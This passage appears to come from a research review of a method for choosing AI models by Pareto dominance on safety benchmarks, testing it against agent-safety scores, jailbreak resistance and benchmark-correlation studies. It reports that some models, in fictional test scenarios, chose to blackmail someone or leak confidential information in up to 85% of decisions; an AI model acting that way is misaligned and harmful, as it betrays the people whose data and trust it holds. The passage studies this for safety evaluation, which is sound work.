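Wegel and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so their experiments test the removal of dominated models but not the small covers on which the paper bases its theory of hedging. The experiments also don't test the paper's rule for weighting the Pareto-optimal models, which uses the density of the cover as a starting weight, so it remains unknown whether favouring proper trade-offs helps on real benchmarks.

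There is also no comparison with the simplest alternative, choosing the model with the best average benchmark score. That rule needs no examples of the new task, and it might do well on HELM if the tasks all draw on general ability. The worst-case rule is a weaker baseline because a single difficult benchmark can determine which model is chosen.

All 140 of the three-benchmark combinations on HELM reuse the same seven tasks and 29 models, so they provide narrower evidence than 140 separate tests would. Removing the GPT-4 models also made the Pareto front more varied. A developer with access to GPT-4 at the time would probably have had little reason to hedge on these tasks.

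Most importantly for safety, only two of the tasks come close to measuring harm, and both are in VHELM. FairFace uses photographs of faces. Hateful Memes tests whether a model recognises hateful content, but a model that can recognise a hateful meme may still write one when asked.

### A small check on harm benchmarks

The scores that Wang and colleagues published for 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks allow a rough check of the method. One benchmark stands in for the new harm and the other two for the known harms. In the table below, a pair of models is comparable if one is at least as safe as the other on both known benchmarks and safer on at least one. The pair is reversed if the safer model on the known benchmarks is less safe on the new harm. The last two columns give average safety on the new harm (higher is better).

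| New harm | Comparable pairs | Reversed pairs | Pareto-optimal models | All 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 101 | 55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| InjecAgent | 84 | 38 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| R-Judge specificity | 63 | 17 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

If the benchmarks were unrelated, about half the pairs would be reversed. The known benchmarks were barely better than chance at predicting which model in a pair was safer on AgentHarm and InjecAgent, but did better for R-Judge. Compared with picking any model at random, picking a Pareto-optimal model at random would gain 0.09 on AgentHarm but lose 0.07 on InjecAgent.

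Pruning lowered the best available safety score less. It kept the safest model on R-Judge. On InjecAgent, the safest remaining model scored 0.07 worse than the safest overall, and on AgentHarm it scored 0.12 worse. The AgentHarm loss falls to 0.04 without Llama-3.1-8B, whose high score is doubtful.

Individual reversals were much larger, up to 0.65 on AgentHarm, 0.55 on InjecAgent and 0.69 on R-Judge. The R-Judge figure is fragile because it comes from a pair of models whose InjecAgent scores differ by only 0.01. Noise can't easily explain the AgentHarm figure. Mistral-Large beats Llama-3.1-8B by 0.46 on R-Judge and 0.49 on InjecAgent, but scores 0.24 for safety on AgentHarm, compared with Llama's 0.89. Adding GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, as a third known benchmark doesn't remove this reversal, since Mistral-Large also scores higher on it.

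This check is much smaller than the HELM experiments, and it uses two known benchmarks rather than the three used for the HELM median. With more benchmarks, fewer pairs would be comparable, so weak monotonicity would be easier to satisfy but pruning would help less.

### Harms outside the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also compared the three benchmarks with outside measures, including resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They gave the models 50 forbidden requests, each in three published jailbreak templates. Safety on AgentHarm predicted resistance well, with a rank correlation of +0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge. When they resampled the developers, the 95% interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97.

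The strong relation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is encouraging for a developer whose new harm resembles an old one. It is also expected, since both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent showed no clear relation with jailbreak resistance (−0.11 and +0.21). The AgentHarm result is also less certain because two models had no usable score. The correlation stays positive whatever their scores might have been, but under some assumptions about them the interval includes zero.

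The other outside measure was how models behaved in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. None of the three safety benchmarks clearly predicted this behaviour. Their adjusted correlations with good conduct were +0.37 for R-Judge specificity, +0.28 for InjecAgent and +0.13 for AgentHarm, and none was statistically significant. This is discouraging for the hospital's problem because the scenarios include leaks, but 20 or so models are too few to rule out a useful relation.

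Models with higher general knowledge scores tended to behave worse in the scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models, with an interval from −0.85 to +0.09, and it shrank to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the set to 40 models. o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had similar knowledge scores, but o3-mini acted safely in 99% of decisions and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

The same knowledge scores correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. On the 20 models with both results, the scores' correlation with good conduct was about 1.0 lower than their correlation with task success (interval 0.49 to 1.48). So even if HELM's accuracy tasks predict one another well, that is weak evidence that safety benchmarks predict new harms. A developer who pruned models using only capability benchmarks could discard the ones that behave best.

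### What safety benchmarks measure

Weak monotonicity is more plausible when the known benchmarks measure something the new harm also depends on. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. After dropping eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or barely separated the models, they found that capability benchmarks in the same group mostly ranked the models alike, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Correlations between benchmarks within the groups for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content were frequently near or below zero.

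A shared name is therefore a poor reason to expect one safety benchmark to predict another. "Bias" or "refusal" can cover several different behaviours, so a weak correlation doesn't show that either benchmark is bad. Benchmarks of privacy, ethics, bias and unsafe behaviour also correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For example, BBQ accuracy, a common measure of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found similar evidence across 26 small language models and five sets of safety tests. Safety scores showed no consistent trend with model size overall, but BBQ scores rose more consistently as models got larger.

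The scoring method can create agreement too. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored by a language model tended to rank models similarly, whatever their subject. Once they accounted for this, benchmarks on the same subject were no more similar than others. When they separated three scoring formats instead of two, the subject did matter, but about half as much as the format. A developer could therefore find that scores for several known harms predict one another well but don't predict scores for a new harm that reviewers score differently.

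In this study, models that did better on refusal benchmarks clearly tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks. This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the audits of finished models discussed earlier, and a good reason to include both kinds of benchmark. If a developer used only refusal benchmarks, dominance would favour the models most likely to refuse harmless requests.

Two benchmarks can give opposite results on whether a model has become safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, after further training on mathematics problems, gave harmful answers much less often than the original on SORRY-Bench but more often on BeaverTails-Intent. A developer who knew only the SORRY-Bench result would have discarded the original model, even though it was safer on BeaverTails-Intent.

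Safety benchmarks are also limited in what they cover. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks that people already knew about. In 79%, the main or only measure was a pass or fail rate, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity. A model that fails less often but more seriously can therefore dominate another on the benchmarks and still do more harm in use.

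Some differences between tests and real use don't harm the method. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's rate of failing to refuse a type of request by how common that type is in real use. In tests, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of sexual content requests. These types made up 0.05% and 5.93% of real requests, so the formula gives about one self-harm failure per 90,000 real requests and one sexual content failure per 110. (The paper's table has a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its formula.) If a new service differs from the benchmarks only in how common each type of request is, weak monotonicity still holds, because the new risk is a weighted sum of the old ones. It isn't guaranteed for a harm that none of the benchmarks contains.

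### Training to the benchmarks

Weak monotonicity can hold for a set of models and then fail once developers train for better benchmark scores. Yu and colleagues describe this danger as an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people target it.

Suppose a developer trains model E on requests much like those in the two benchmarks, then adds it to models A, B and C from the earlier example. E complies with 4% of harmful requests and refuses 3% of harmless ones, so it dominates the other three. But its training did nothing to stop it from leaking patients' records, and it leaks more of them than B does. Under the front-only rule, the developer discards A, B and C before the forty conversations begin. The developer may then learn from the conversations that E leaks records, but will have no other model left to choose.

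One badly overtrained model can therefore remove every good one. Ordinary selection doesn't have this weakness, and neither does the adaptive rule when there are at least as many examples as models. A developer who wants to prune could keep E as a candidate but let it eliminate other models only if it also does well on a benchmark that wasn't used in its training.

A larger benchmark solves only part of the problem. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies how many test cases a benchmark needs to keep its scores accurate as developers submit models and adapt to the results. It proves that publishing the set of non-dominated models requires at least as many cases as publishing weighted scores, and that roughly the same number is enough. With enough cases, developers can't gain much by fitting the particular questions in the test, but they can still train a model to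 do well on that type of question without making it safer elsewhere.

### A direct test

The scores that Desai and colleagues released would allow a much better test than the one with 18 models. It would take little computing, because the models have already answered the questions. A researcher could adapt the HELM experiment as follows:

1. Choose a few safety benchmarks as the known harms, including both refusal and over-refusal, and a benchmark from a different group, such as privacy, as the new harm.
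2. Split the new benchmark's cases in half, draw samples of 10, 20 and 40 from one half to choose a model, and use the other half to measure its risk.
3. Compare the front-only rule with ordinary selection, the best average score, and selection from a random list as long as the front.
4. Repeat the test with covers at several tolerances, and with known and new harms that use different scoring methods.
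5. Check whether the results hold when one developer's models are left out, and when the known results come from older models and the choice is among newer ones.

The random list is a useful control because a Pareto front can look informative when it isn't. With 53 models and three unrelated benchmarks, about 11 models would be Pareto-optimal by chance. If the front-only rule did no better than a random list of 11, the benchmarks would not have helped select models.

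Even this test would leave out some of the harms that matter most for agents. Desai and colleagues included only single-turn tasks, so their data can't show whether the method works for an agent that reads a hospital's records over many steps.
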